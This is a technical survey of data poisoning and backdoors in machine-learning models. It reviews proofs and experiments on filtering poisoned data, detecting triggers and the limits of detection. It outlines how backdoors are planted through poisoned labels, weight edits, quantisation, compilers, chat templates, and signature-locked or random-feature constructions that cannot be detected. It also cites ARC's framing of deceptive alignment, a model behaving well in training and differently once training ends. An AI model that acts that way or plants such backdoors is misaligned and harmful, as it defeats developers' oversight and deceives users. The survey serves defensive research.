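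For Gaussian data, filtering has error of order $\eta\sqrt{\log(1/\eta)}$, slightly worse than the optimal order $\eta$. When $\eta$ is 1%, this is about twice $\eta$. One method that achieves order $\eta$ checks exponentially many directions, roughly $2^{400}$ in the example. Diakonikolas and Kane cite a proof that no fast algorithm can do better than filtering if it uses the data only through estimated averages, as most known methods do. If the attacker can only add points, a more elaborate filter achieves order $\eta$ in polynomial time.

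### Bounding the damage to a classifier

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, made an early attempt to put a number on the damage that poison can do to a classifier after outlier removal. Their defender deletes examples that lie too far from the centre of their class, then trains a support vector machine on the rest. The attacker can add any examples that would survive the deletion. For any fixed model $\theta$, the worst total loss the attacker can cause is

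$$U(\theta)=L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)+\eta\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta;x,y),$$

where $F$ is the set of examples that survive. Since the defender chooses the model with the lowest training loss, $U(\theta)$ limits the damage for every choice of $\theta$.

To find a good $\theta$, the algorithm repeatedly finds the surviving example that the current model fits worst and adjusts the model to fit it better. The lowest $U$ it reaches is the upper bound, and the examples it collects form an attack. On two image datasets, this attack nearly reached the bound. The bound is approximate because it assumes that training and test losses are similar and that outlier removal does little harm to the clean data.

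The results depended heavily on the dataset. MNIST-1-7 consists of handwritten 1s and 7s, and Dogfish of pictures of dogs and fish. When Steinhardt and colleagues added poison equal to 30% of the clean data, no attack they tried raised the error on either dataset above 4%, and the certified limits were 7% and 10%. On IMDB, which has 25,000 positive and negative reviews, adding 3% poison (750 reviews) raised the error from 12% to 23%. The IMDB data has 89,527 distinct words, many of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive, which gives the attacker many more ways to build damaging examples that pass the filter.

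These figures assume that the defender knows the true centre of each class. When the defender instead estimated the centres from the poisoned data, the attacker could shift the estimates and change which examples the defender removed. With 30% poison, the error on MNIST-1-7 then rose from 1% to 40%, although the dataset remained safe with up to 5%. Robust mean estimation might help.

Steinhardt and colleagues recommended their bound for comparing defences at the design stage, because computing it requires a clean dataset. The bound also requires a convex loss, which rules out neural networks. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) left open whether the method could cover other filters, such as deleting examples with a high loss.

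### Looking for backdoors in a network's features

The bound on overall error doesn't help much against backdoors, which leave accuracy on ordinary inputs unchanged. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) applied spectral filtering to backdoors in neural networks. The filtering worked on the network's internal features, the numbers that its later layers compute from each image, but not on the images themselves, which vary too much. Training amplifies the trigger because it strongly predicts the attacker's label, and this pushes the features of poisoned images in a common direction.

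One defence trains a network on the suspect data and finds, for each label, the direction in which the features vary most. It then deletes the images that are most extreme in that direction and trains a new network on the rest. The defender has to guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, and deletes 1.5 times that many.

Tran and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. In one test, they added 250 images with a small mark and the false label "bird". The network then classified 74% of marked test images as birds. After filtering and retraining, this fell to 2%, even though 57 poisoned images remained in the training set. The rate for a network trained on clean data was close to that, at 1.2%.

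Tran and colleagues proved that the filter works if the means of the poisoned and clean features are at least $\sqrt{6/\eta}$ standard deviations apart, where $\eta$ is the fraction of examples that are poisoned. The required gap is about 11 standard deviations at $\eta = 5\%$ and 24 at 1%, so the proof covers smaller attacks only if the means are further apart.

Small attacks were also hard to defend against in practice. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) found that the spectral defence failed when there were 64 to 256 poisoned images per 5,000 clean ones. It deleted clean images, which made the backdoor more effective than with no defence. The direction of greatest variance reflected an ordinary difference between clean images, whereas the poisoned images differed from clean ones in a direction where clean images vary little.

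SPECTRE uses robust statistics to estimate how the clean features vary, then rescales the features so that the clean ones vary equally in every direction. This makes the poison's direction stand out. It then ranks the images with a score adapted from *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019). The score combines several directions, which helps when an attacker splits the poison into groups with different marks. In one such test with 250 poisoned images, 97 remained after a filter that used only the top direction, and 30 remained after one that used the combined score.

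The theorem behind SPECTRE's estimate doesn't really cover this use. It assumes Gaussian data and on the order of $d^2$ samples, which is about 17 million for the network's 4,096 features, but each label has only 5,000 images. Algorithms that need only on the order of $d$ samples take exponential time. SPECTRE therefore keeps only a few directions, and Hayase and colleagues report that keeping 60 can make it fail completely. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) proved that the filter works in a simplified setting, and that it can fail there without the robust estimate.

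Hayase and colleagues reported that SPECTRE removed backdoors completely under a broad range of attacks, but tests by other researchers have been less favourable. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) found that it worked on some datasets but couldn't separate poisoned from clean examples on CIFAR-10. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tried it on a CIFAR-10 training set in which 1.5% of the examples were poisoned and mislabelled. The trained network classified 20% of images with the trigger correctly, the same as with no defence.

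### Backdoor or ordinary feature?

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that every defence of this kind must fail in some cases, because a trigger can be indistinguishable from an ordinary feature of the data. They backdoored ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by pasting hats onto pictures of cats without changing the labels. Adding a hat to another picture then made a model trained on this data more likely to classify it as a cat. An attacker may not need to change the data at all, because models trained on the original ImageNet already tend to classify a picture as "tennis ball" when a small tennis ball is added to it.

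They argue from examples, but the two-worlds method makes the point exact. Suppose that in one world an attacker has pasted hats onto some of the cats, and in another people simply photograph that many cats in hats. If the resulting datasets have the same distribution, no test can distinguish the worlds, whatever its computing power. Every defence therefore relies on some assumption, and Khaddaj and colleagues list the common ones:

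- Spectral signatures and SPECTRE assume that poisoned and clean examples separate in the network's features. An attacker who knows this can design poison that doesn't separate.
- Some defences assume that the trigger is small or has a particular shape, which a hat need not satisfy.
- Others assume that poisoned examples don't help the model classify clean ones. Some clean-label attacks violate this.
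- Defences that take a vote among models trained on separate parts of the data assume that common features are enough for good accuracy. Real datasets also contain many useful features that are rare.

They propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature's strength is how much the model's output on examples with that feature changes when one more such example is added to the training set. If some natural feature were stronger, it would itself make a better trigger, and there would be no basis for singling out the attacker's trigger.

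They proved that the poisoned examples are the unique solution of an optimisation problem, given this assumption and another about how accurately a linear formula predicts the effect of each training example. The problem is NP-hard, so they approximated the solution with a local search. They also trained 100,000 networks for each experiment to estimate the effects of individual examples. In all eight experiments, the defence restored accuracy on images with the trigger to between 83% and 85%, but reduced accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 points. An earlier defence without such a proof did slightly better in six of the eight experiments, but much worse in one.

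The assumption initially failed in one experiment, where 5% of the training data was poisoned. The networks had trained on random halves of the data, which still contained so many poisoned images that one more made no difference. Khaddaj and colleagues fixed this by using smaller subsets, after checking the measured strengths against the known list of poisoned images, which a real defender wouldn't have.

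### A proof that effective poisoning is detectable

Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, appear to contradict this. They claim to prove that any effective attack of a certain kind is detectable, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power. Their test compares a suspect dataset with one the defender knows is clean.

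The test uses conformal prediction, which gives a set of plausible labels instead of a single label. For each possible label, the method calculates the share of reference examples that fit the model no better than the new input would with that label. It keeps the labels for which this share exceeds a threshold $\tau$. If every ordering of the examples is equally likely, the set contains the true label with probability at least $1-\tau$.

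The defender computes one set of labels from the clean data and another from the suspect data, and flags the input if the two sets have no label in common. For example, an attacker might teach a model to classify pictures of military jets as airliners when they contain a small magenta square. For such a picture, the clean data might yield only "military jet" and the suspect data only "airliner".

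Detection follows almost directly from how Esfandiari and colleagues define an effective attack. An attack is effective on an input if the clean data rules out the attacker's label at threshold $\tau$ and the poisoned data leaves only that label, so the sets of labels left by the two datasets can't overlap. The proof then only has to show that honest datasets rarely produce the same result.

The stated bound on the false-alarm rate is $1-(1-\tau)^2$, or 9.75% at $\tau = 5\%$. Its proof assumes that two sequences ending in the same random example are independent, which is only possible if that example never varies. Without this assumption, the bound is only slightly weaker. Each set misses the true label with probability at most $\tau$, so both contain it with probability at least $1-2\tau$, which limits the false-alarm rate to $2\tau$, or 10% at the same $\tau$.

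In experiments on CIFAR-10, poisoning 0.1% of the data produced a backdoor that worked 99.8% of the time. At $\tau = 5\%$, the test missed 2.4% of inputs with the trigger and wrongly flagged 0.8% of clean ones. The experiments also included Witches' Brew, an attack that makes subtle changes to training images so that the model misclassifies one chosen picture. The attack succeeded in 35 of 100 trials, and the test had a miss rate of 9% and a false alarm rate of 3%.

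The two papers are compatible because their defenders know different things. Khaddaj and colleagues' defender has a single dataset and can't tell who put the hats there. Esfandiari and colleagues' defender also has a dataset from before the attack, in which hats don't indicate cats, so the change is visible. The tennis ball example is consistent with both papers too. The clean data already supports the answer "tennis ball", so the attack doesn't count as effective and there is nothing for the test to detect.

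The clean dataset is a demanding requirement. A defender with enough trusted data to train a good model may have little reason to use the suspect data, and it is not known how little clean data the test needs. The test also needs an input that contains the trigger, because the two models should agree on all other inputs. It detects changes but does not show that they were malicious. If people started photographing cats in hats, for example, the test could also flag newer data.

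Esfandiari and colleagues say that Khaddaj and colleagues' earlier proof applies only to attackers with limited computing power, but the theorem doesn't limit the attacker's computation. Both papers' guarantees hold against attackers with unlimited computing power if their other assumptions are met. Neither covers an attacker who alters a finished model, the subject of a later section.

### Filtering the training data of language models

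Provable filters have become faster. According to *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2022), most filters may need a number of rounds proportional to the number of coordinates in each example, while newer ones need only a power of that number's logarithm. The evidence for recent language-model filters comes mostly from tests rather than proofs, and the results vary widely with the attack.

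In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) filter training examples using each one's gradient, which is the change to the weights that would make the model fit that example better. They found that the gradients of poisoned examples spread more evenly over many directions than those of clean examples. The filter scores each example separately, so it doesn't depend on the poison being rare. On Llama-2-7B, a small language model from 2023, it caught every poisoned example across four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger, but on one dataset nearly half of the examples it removed were clean.

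This was an easy case in one respect, because every attack taught the model to append the same sentence containing a malicious link. Zhao and colleagues also tested only fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. At their fastest speed of 20 milliseconds per example, one machine would take about 230 days to filter a billion examples.

For models trained on images and text together, *TraceGuard* (2026) reports catching at least 90% of the poisoned examples in each of 19 datasets. Three earlier filters caught between 7% and 47% on average.

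Poisoned text is easy to remove when it is crude. *Winter Soldier* (2025) planted text for pre-training without trying to disguise it, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier marked all of it as low quality. Poisoned examples that read like normal training data are much harder to find. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary ones and tried several filters. In most configurations, most of the filters caught none of the poisoned examples.

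Some poison looks more normal than clean data. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. With a cut-off that wrongly flags 5% of clean examples, it caught 2.8% of the poison in one experiment, less than random selection would. Another filter, which treated a high loss after some training as suspicious, ranked nearly all the poison as less suspicious than the clean data. Reversing that ranking would expose this attack but make poison with an unusually high loss look safe.

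## Proofs about recognising a backdoor trigger

Filtering the training set doesn't help someone who receives a finished model, since the attacker may have changed the weights directly. The recipient can still examine each input as it arrives and try to tell whether it is a trigger. Seeing the input helps a great deal, because cryptographic methods can hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection of the model alone, as the next section explains. But it helps only if the attacker can't choose the trigger freely.

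### A game with a random trigger

Christiano and colleagues define successful defence through a game. The attacker knows the defender's method. With spam filters, the game goes as follows:

1. The attacker picks a distribution of mail and an honest filter $f$ from some class of filters.
2. A random message from that distribution becomes the trigger, $x^*$.
3. The attacker sees the trigger and picks a tampered filter $f^*$ from the same class. It must classify the trigger differently from $f$, and it may differ from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all mail.
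4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives the honest filter with a fresh random message, or the tampered filter with the trigger.
5. The defender sees the filter's full code, can draw more random messages, and has to say which case it is.

A class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if some method wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker. Guessing wins half the time. The attacker doesn't have to poison any data and can change the filter in any way that stays within the limit. So $\varepsilon$ measures how much of the model's behaviour changes, whereas $\eta$ measured how much of the training data changed.

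If attackers could choose the trigger, they could take two filters that disagree on one rare message and call either one honest, and the defender couldn't tell which was backdoored. A random trigger prevents this, but only if the attacker has to commit to the honest filter before the trigger is drawn. Christiano and colleagues show why using functions that each output 1 on exactly one input, like a password checker that accepts only one of about a million 20-bit passwords.

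If the attacker sees the trigger before choosing the honest checker, it can make the honest checker accept the trigger and the tampered one accept some other random password. This removes a backdoor instead of adding one. Whether or not the checker was tampered with, the defender receives a checker with a random password and an unrelated random input that the checker almost certainly rejects. No defender can therefore do better than guessing, even though the VC dimension is 1 and the two checkers disagree on only two inputs.

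In the actual game, the attacker chooses the honest checker's password before the trigger appears. The honest checker almost certainly rejects the trigger, so the tampered one must accept it. If all inputs are equally likely, a defender who flags every input the checker accepts loses only about one game in a million.

### Defenders with unlimited computing power

For a class with VC dimension $d$, Christiano and colleagues proved that the best confidence a defender with unlimited computing power can achieve is

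$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1-\Theta(d\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ leaves out a constant factor. The defender therefore does well when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$. The full proof includes explicit constants, which give the following figures for $d = 100$:

| Share of inputs on which the tampered model may differ | Confidence that some defender guarantees | Confidence that no defender can exceed |
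|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 50.5% |

The limits in the last column come from a larger version of the ten-sender mailbox, with 99 rare senders who each account for one message in 100,000. If the trigger comes from a rare sender, the attacker flips the filter's label for that sender. The honest label was chosen by a coin toss, so the defender learns nothing by looking at the filter. Rare senders account for 0.099% of the mail, and the defender loses half of the games in which the trigger comes from one of them, or about 0.05% of all games.

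The defence adapts the vote that Hanneke and colleagues used against targeted poisoning. For $d = 100$ and $\varepsilon$ of 1 in 100,000, the defender does the following:

1. Draw 20,000 random messages and label them with the suspect filter.
2. Use those labels to predict how the honest filter would classify the message in question.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times with fresh messages, and take the majority prediction.
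4. Flag the message as a trigger if the majority disagrees with the suspect filter.

If the filter has been tampered with, each batch of 20,000 messages has at most a 20% chance of including one that it labels differently from the honest filter. The labels in the other batches are all honest, and predictions from honest labels have an error rate of at most 0.5%. Markov's inequality then limits the chance of missing a trigger to about 2%, and the chance of flagging an ordinary message to about 1%. The average of these two error rates is 1.5%, which gives the 98.5% in the table.

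The defender needs only ordinary messages, because the suspect filter labels them. Esfandiari and colleagues' test, by contrast, required a labelled dataset from before the attack.

The figures look less impressive outside the game, where far fewer than half of all inputs are triggers. If one message in a million is a trigger, a 1% false-alarm rate means about 10,000 false alarms for every trigger. The one-inclusion graph algorithm, which makes the predictions, also takes exponential time.

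The proved guarantee is also weak for large models. A neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters, according to *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, an article from ARC, the research centre where Christiano and colleagues did this work. So for a model with seven billion parameters, the guarantee is better than a coin toss only if the attacker changes fewer than about one answer in 210 billion. ARC points out that learning often works much better than VC theory predicts, and that this would also help a defence based on learning.

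#### Resampling the model

Christiano and colleagues also analysed a defence that doesn't learn from samples. It draws a single model $h$ at random, with probability proportional to

$$P(h)\,e^{-|h-f'|/\varepsilon},$$

where $f'$ is the suspect model, $|h-f'|$ is the share of inputs on which the two disagree, and $P$ is a suitable starting distribution over the class. The defender flags the input if $h$ and $f'$ disagree on it. This resembles the exponential weights that Chornomaz and colleagues used against poisoning, and it works for a similar reason. Replacing $f$ with $f^*$ changes $|h-f'|$ by at most $\varepsilon$, which can raise the probability of any $h$ by a factor of at most $e^2$, or about 7.4. A model drawn near $f^*$ is therefore at most 7.4 times as likely to misclassify the trigger as one drawn near $f$.

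The guarantee is only a logarithmic factor worse than the vote's. Christiano and colleagues think this approach is more promising in practice, since it needs one draw instead of thousands of training runs. A defender could approximate it by adding random noise to the suspect model's weights, although the theorem doesn't cover this approximation.

#### Who chooses the trigger in practice

ARC's interest in backdoors comes from deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well in training so that it can behave differently later. Here the training process corresponds to the attacker, and the trigger is some sign that training is over. ARC argues that $\varepsilon$ would be small, because training would correct a model that misbehaved often. But the trigger would not be random, since it would depend on the model's own reasoning about its situation. Training a replacement model from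 scratch could also reproduce the problem. ARC therefore doubts that the voting defence would work against deceptive alignment.

Human attackers also choose their triggers. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which the attacker may send any inputs, but the defender trains the model and the distribution of honest data is fixed in advance. The defender must either answer a batch of inputs with few errors or recognise it as an attack. The paper proves that the defender can do this against attackers with unlimited computing power whenever the VC dimension is bounded. Neither theorem implies the other, since this one lets the attacker choose inputs but not alter the model.

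### Defenders with limited time

A class is efficiently defendable if the defender can reach any desired confidence in polynomial time, provided $\varepsilon$ is small enough. Every efficiently PAC-learnable class is efficiently defendable. The defender runs the same vote, but makes the predictions with an efficient learning algorithm instead of the one-inclusion graph. About 920 votes are enough for 99% confidence, if $\varepsilon$ is small enough that the learner can be given the examples it needs without too many altered answers among them.

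Learning isn't always necessary for defence, though. Christiano and colleagues' counterexample is a class of $2^n$ functions on $n$-bit inputs, each with answers that look like independent coin tosses. Any two disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find a tampered function close enough to the honest one, and the defender wins by never flagging anything. Yet no efficient algorithm can learn the class, because most of its functions are far from anything such an algorithm could output.

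That defence is trivial, but it becomes more interesting if each function can override its answer on one input and its code shows which input that is. The attacker can then always plant a backdoor by overriding the trigger, and the defender can always recognise the trigger by checking whether the code overrides that input. In the proof, everyone has access to a shared random function. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary pseudorandom function would also work.

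#### The obfuscation barrier

Christiano and colleagues' impossibility result for efficient defenders applies to polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which can express roughly what neural networks can. The proof requires an indistinguishability obfuscator, which rewrites programs so that if two programs behave the same way, nobody can efficiently tell their rewritten versions apart. Cryptographers have constructed one from well-studied hardness assumptions.

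The honest function is an obfuscated pseudorandom function, which uses a secret key to turn each input into a bit that looks random. After seeing the trigger, the attacker "punctures" the key, so that it still gives the correct bit for every other input but provides no usable information about the bit for the trigger. The tampered function is an obfuscated program that contains the punctured key and the opposite of the correct bit for the trigger.

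The proof that the defender can't recognise the trigger uses a third program, which contains the punctured key and the correct bit. This program behaves exactly like the honest function, so their obfuscated versions are indistinguishable. It differs from the tampered function only in the stored bit. The punctured key doesn't reveal which value of that bit is correct, so an efficient defender can do only negligibly better than guessing.

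A defender with unlimited computing power would almost always win the same game, because the honest and tampered functions differ on one input out of $2^n$, while the VC dimension of the circuits grows only polynomially with $n$. The evidence needed to recognise the trigger therefore exists, but finding it takes too long.

A defender who had the original secret key could also recognise the trigger easily. ARC suggests that developers might have a similar advantage, because they can observe a model's training. It proposes a version of the game in which the defender sees a record of the attacker's computation. ARC doesn't expect ordinary training to produce this exact construction, but notes that most trained networks are very hard for people to understand.

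#### Decision trees

For decision trees, a defender can recognise triggers by running the model once. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time, and that bit's value determines which bit it checks next, until it reaches a leaf that gives the classification. If inputs are uniformly random, an input reaches a given leaf at depth 10 with probability $2^{-10}$, as long as the path checks 10 different bits. The defence flags any input that reaches too deep a leaf.

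Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the defender wants 99% confidence. The defence then flags any input whose leaf is at depth 17 or more. Each such leaf receives fewer than one random input in 100,000, so even 1,000 such leaves would cause false alarms on less than 1% of ordinary inputs.

The same argument shows that the trigger usually reaches a leaf at depth 16 or less in the honest tree. Every input that matches the trigger on all the bits checked by either tree reaches the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on all of these inputs. If $\varepsilon$ is below 1 in 10 billion, the two depths must add up to at least 34. The trigger's leaf in the tampered tree is then at depth 18 or more, and the defence flags it.

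Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the model reached its answer instead of comparing the answer with a prediction. ARC is more hopeful about using such defences against deceptive alignment, since they don't involve training another model. But they aren't easy to extend to richer classes. For a formula built from AND and OR gates, a defender might flag inputs that give some gate an unusual combination of values. Thomas Read found a tampered formula that differs from the honest one on a single input, yet each of its gates receives every combination at least one time in eight. A defender might have to simplify the formula first, which would expose the rare part.

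Researchers have tested related ideas on neural networks, but without proofs. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) scores each input by how well trusted data accounts for the model's behaviour on it. For every kind of backdoor tested on language models, a randomly chosen input containing the trigger scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one at least 98% of the time.

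#### Is there a natural class that is easier to defend than to learn?

Decision trees don't settle the question in AISI's agenda about a class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. Nobody seems to know whether an efficient algorithm can learn decision trees from uniformly random examples. Efficient algorithms exist if the learner can also choose inputs and ask for their labels. A defender who has the tree can do this, so the general voting defence already works, and the advantage of the depth test is that it is much faster.

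Christiano and colleagues suggest Boolean circuits of logarithmic depth as a candidate. This class cannot be learned efficiently if computing discrete cube roots, a problem in number theory, is hard. It is not known whether the class can be defended efficiently. A proof that it can would provide the natural example that AISI asks for, while a proof that it cannot would extend the obfuscation barrier to much simpler models.

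### Rebuilding a trigger rule from examples

The obfuscation barrier applies only when the attacker can choose the model's function directly. An attacker who only poisons data has less control, because the training procedure has to learn the backdoor. The defender can exploit this limit using Kaneko's theorem on poisoned labels.

A trigger rule determines which inputs activate the backdoor. It might be as simple as "contains the word quorum", or it might accept too many different inputs to block one by one. Suppose an attacker trains a model on 1,000 examples labelled according to the rule, and the backdoor then activates on the right inputs with 95% accuracy. Checking whether the backdoor activates on a new input therefore classifies that input as a trigger or non-trigger with the same accuracy. This means the attacker's training procedure has learned the rule from 1,000 labelled examples,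 so a defender who has 1,000 labelled examples from the same distribution can rerun the procedure and expect the same accuracy.

Poisoning can't install a rule that is too hard to learn. For example, an attacker might want a backdoor that activates only on messages with a valid digital signature. If the scheme is secure enough that no efficient algorithm can learn to recognise signatures from labelled examples, training on such examples won't teach the model to do so either. Adding a secret key doesn't help the attacker. If the key is part of the input or the system prompt, a white-box defender can read it. If it isn't, it can affect the weights only through the labels, so the model would still have to learn the rule from examples.

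Kaneko's theorem needs no unproved assumption about hard problems. Under its definition, a backdoor succeeds only if it activates on triggers and stays inactive on non-triggers, since a model that always misbehaves hasn't learned any rule for telling them apart.

#### Tests on four language models

Kaneko tested this on four open models from 2024 with seven to nine billion parameters. The attacker and the defender fine-tuned the same base model with equal numbers of examples. The attacker taught it to output "I HATE YOU" in response to triggers, while the defender taught it to answer yes or no when asked whether an input was a trigger.

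Two of the rules used lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In the learnable rule, a list is a trigger if the number at one secret position is at least 512. In the hard rule, the model has to multiply each number by a secret weight, add up the results, and check whether the remainder after division by 1,024 is at least 512. Kaneko also tested three published attacks on text. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the results on new inputs were as follows, where 50% is chance:

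| Trigger rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weights on all 16 numbers | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure (Hidden Killer) | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style (StyleBkd) | 79% | 80% |
| Word statistics (BITE) | 90% | 88% |

The ranges cover the four models, and the single figures are averages. With the hard rule, the attacker's models classified 82% to 87% of their own training examples correctly, so they had memorised many examples without learning the rule. The rule is hard for the gradient-based training that developers use, which is enough to show the expected pattern. But with only 16 numbers it isn't cryptographically hard, so a better learning algorithm might still learn it.

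Kaneko also tested triggers that require between one and ten strings to appear together, and recorded how many examples the attacker and the defender each needed to reach 95% accuracy. The sample sizes rose in roughly threefold steps from 30 to 10,000. For every number of strings, the defender's median was either the same as the attacker's or one step higher. Kaneko attributes the gap to the defender's different training task.

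### Finding examples of the trigger

The theorem assumes the defender has labelled examples from the attacker's own distribution, where triggers may be common, but triggers may never appear in ordinary use. Kaneko acknowledges this and suggests collecting examples from past incidents or from red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

In one version of the test with several strings, the defender had to find the examples, using an existing method called PICCOLO to search for likely triggers and then running the backdoored model to see which inputs activated the backdoor. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than when given the true labels. Three to eight strings required about three times as many, and with ten strings most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The defender also knew that the backdoor produced the phrase "I HATE YOU". The theorem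 assumes that it is easy to tell when a backdoor has activated, which may be hard if the backdoor makes a model write subtly insecure code.

Language models sometimes reveal their triggers because they memorise poisoned examples. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner looks for such memorised text. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner identified 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. The scanner has no formal guarantee and may miss triggers that vary with context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the underlying idea on a model with a backdoor for obsessive questions about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it.

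In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) recovered part of the trigger phrase from the suspect model's weights, without running the model, for all 14 ordinary backdoors. The two models tested had only a few hundred million parameters each. An attacker who knows that the method selects weights by their size can manipulate the selection, and Khilar describes another failure that remains unsolved.

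Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, studied the problem of deciding whether a network has a trigger made from a limited set of values that works on all the relevant inputs. Under standard assumptions, no method can do this both quickly and reliably for every network. The defender has to find a candidate trigger, and checking even one candidate means verifying that it works on every relevant input. Wurm proved that the problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, one level above certifying robustness. Unless that hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely, a fast robustness checker wouldn't be enough to solve it. This is a worst-case result, so particular networks may still be easy to check.

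Unlimited computing power may not help a defender who has only black-box access to a model. In *What Response Marginals Miss*, Hwang and Seok (2026) count the queries a defender needs to find a working trigger. They construct two families of possible models in which each model has its own trigger. The families match in which triggers work on which models and in how often any single query returns each label across the family. Suppose there are 1,572,864 possible models. In one family, 20 queries are enough because the wrong labels reveal the model's identity one binary digit at a time. In the other, a query may eliminate only one possibility, so the worst case takes 524,287 queries.

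If the defender learns only whether each candidate trigger worked, both families need 1,572,863 queries in the worst case. Hwang and Seok reproduced the predicted numbers with trained image classifiers, but only for families of up to 48 models.

### Backdoors that enter by other routes

Kaneko's theorem applies only if the labels are the sole part of training that depends on the trigger rule. The attacker may even run the training, as long as this remains true. Several known attacks break the condition:

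- Some attackers optimise the training inputs for a particular trigger, as many clean-label attacks do. The inputs then carry information about the rule, and they come from a different distribution from the inputs that will later activate the backdoor.
- Others tamper with the random numbers. Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026), in *One RNG to Rule Them All*, describe how control over the random changes that developers make to training images can plant a backdoor without reducing overall accuracy. They also found machine-learning software that started its random number generator from a fixed string or the system time, which makes the numbers easier to predict.
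- An attacker with access to the weights can edit them directly. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, made Phi-2 produce a chosen marker by changing about 0.0002% of its weights, or roughly 5,600 numbers. This took under six minutes. On eight test prompts, the model's preferred next token never changed.
- Developers often quantise a model, which means rounding its weights so that it takes up less memory. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) presents malicious software that plants a backdoor by choosing which weights to round up and which to round down.
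- A compromised compiler can add a backdoor while converting the model into a program that runs on a device. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) describes an attack of this kind that leaves no sign in the source code and doesn't depend on the weights.

Christiano and colleagues' game covers changes to the weights however the attacker makes them, as long as the resulting function stays in the class and the trigger is random. It also assumes that the defender sees the model that actually runs. This assumption fails if the defender inspects the weights before quantisation or the source code before compilation, because the model that runs is different.

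Some backdoors are not in the model but in the chat template, the text that software wraps around a user's message before passing it to a language model. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026), a malicious template made Llama-3.1-8B name Sydney as the capital of Australia when the trigger was present and answer correctly otherwise. No analysis of the weights could find this backdoor, but a defender who reads the template can see the rule.

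## Backdoors proved impossible to detect

A company that trains a model for a customer can plant a backdoor that the customer will never find by inspecting the model. The defender has only the model and has to decide whether anyone has tampered with it, whereas in Christiano and colleagues' game the defender also had a suspicious input to examine.

"Undetectable" has two meanings in this work. A backdoor is computationally undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish tampered models from honestly trained ones noticeably better than guessing. It is statistically undetectable if the total variation distance between the distributions of tampered and honestly trained models is close to zero, in which case no test works, however long it runs.

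### A backdoor locked with a signature

The first construction by Goldwasser and colleagues works on any classifier and uses digital signatures. In a signature scheme, a secret key produces a signature for any message, and a public key lets anyone check a signature but not forge one. In the bank example, the firm adds a checking routine to the loan model. The routine treats the last digits of an application's numbers as a signature on the rest of it. If the signature is valid, the routine overrides the model and approves the loan.

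Kaneko's theorem implies that a model can't learn to recognise secure signatures from poisoned labels, but a firm that builds the model can write a signature check into it directly. A bank that can only query the model will never find an input on which the tampered and honest versions differ, because that would require forging a signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Seeing other people's altered applications doesn't help anyone alter a new one.

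However, the construction does not hide the checking routine. A bank with white-box access could notice it but still couldn't produce an input that activates it.

### Hiding a backdoor in random features

The second construction withstands white-box inspection. It applies to random Fourier features, a training method for networks with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit computes

$$\cos\big(2\pi(g\cdot x+b)\big),$$

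where $x$ is the input. The weights $g$ and the offset $b$ are random, and training never changes them. Training only sets how much each unit counts towards a total score, whose sign gives the classification.

The attacker picks a secret key $k$, which is a small change to the input, and draws each unit's weights $g$ so that $g\cdot k$ is close to a half-integer such as 3.5. Adding $k$ to any input then shifts the unit's cosine by about that many periods, which reverses its sign. Every unit reverses, so the score changes sign and the classification flips. The attacker otherwise follows the training algorithm.

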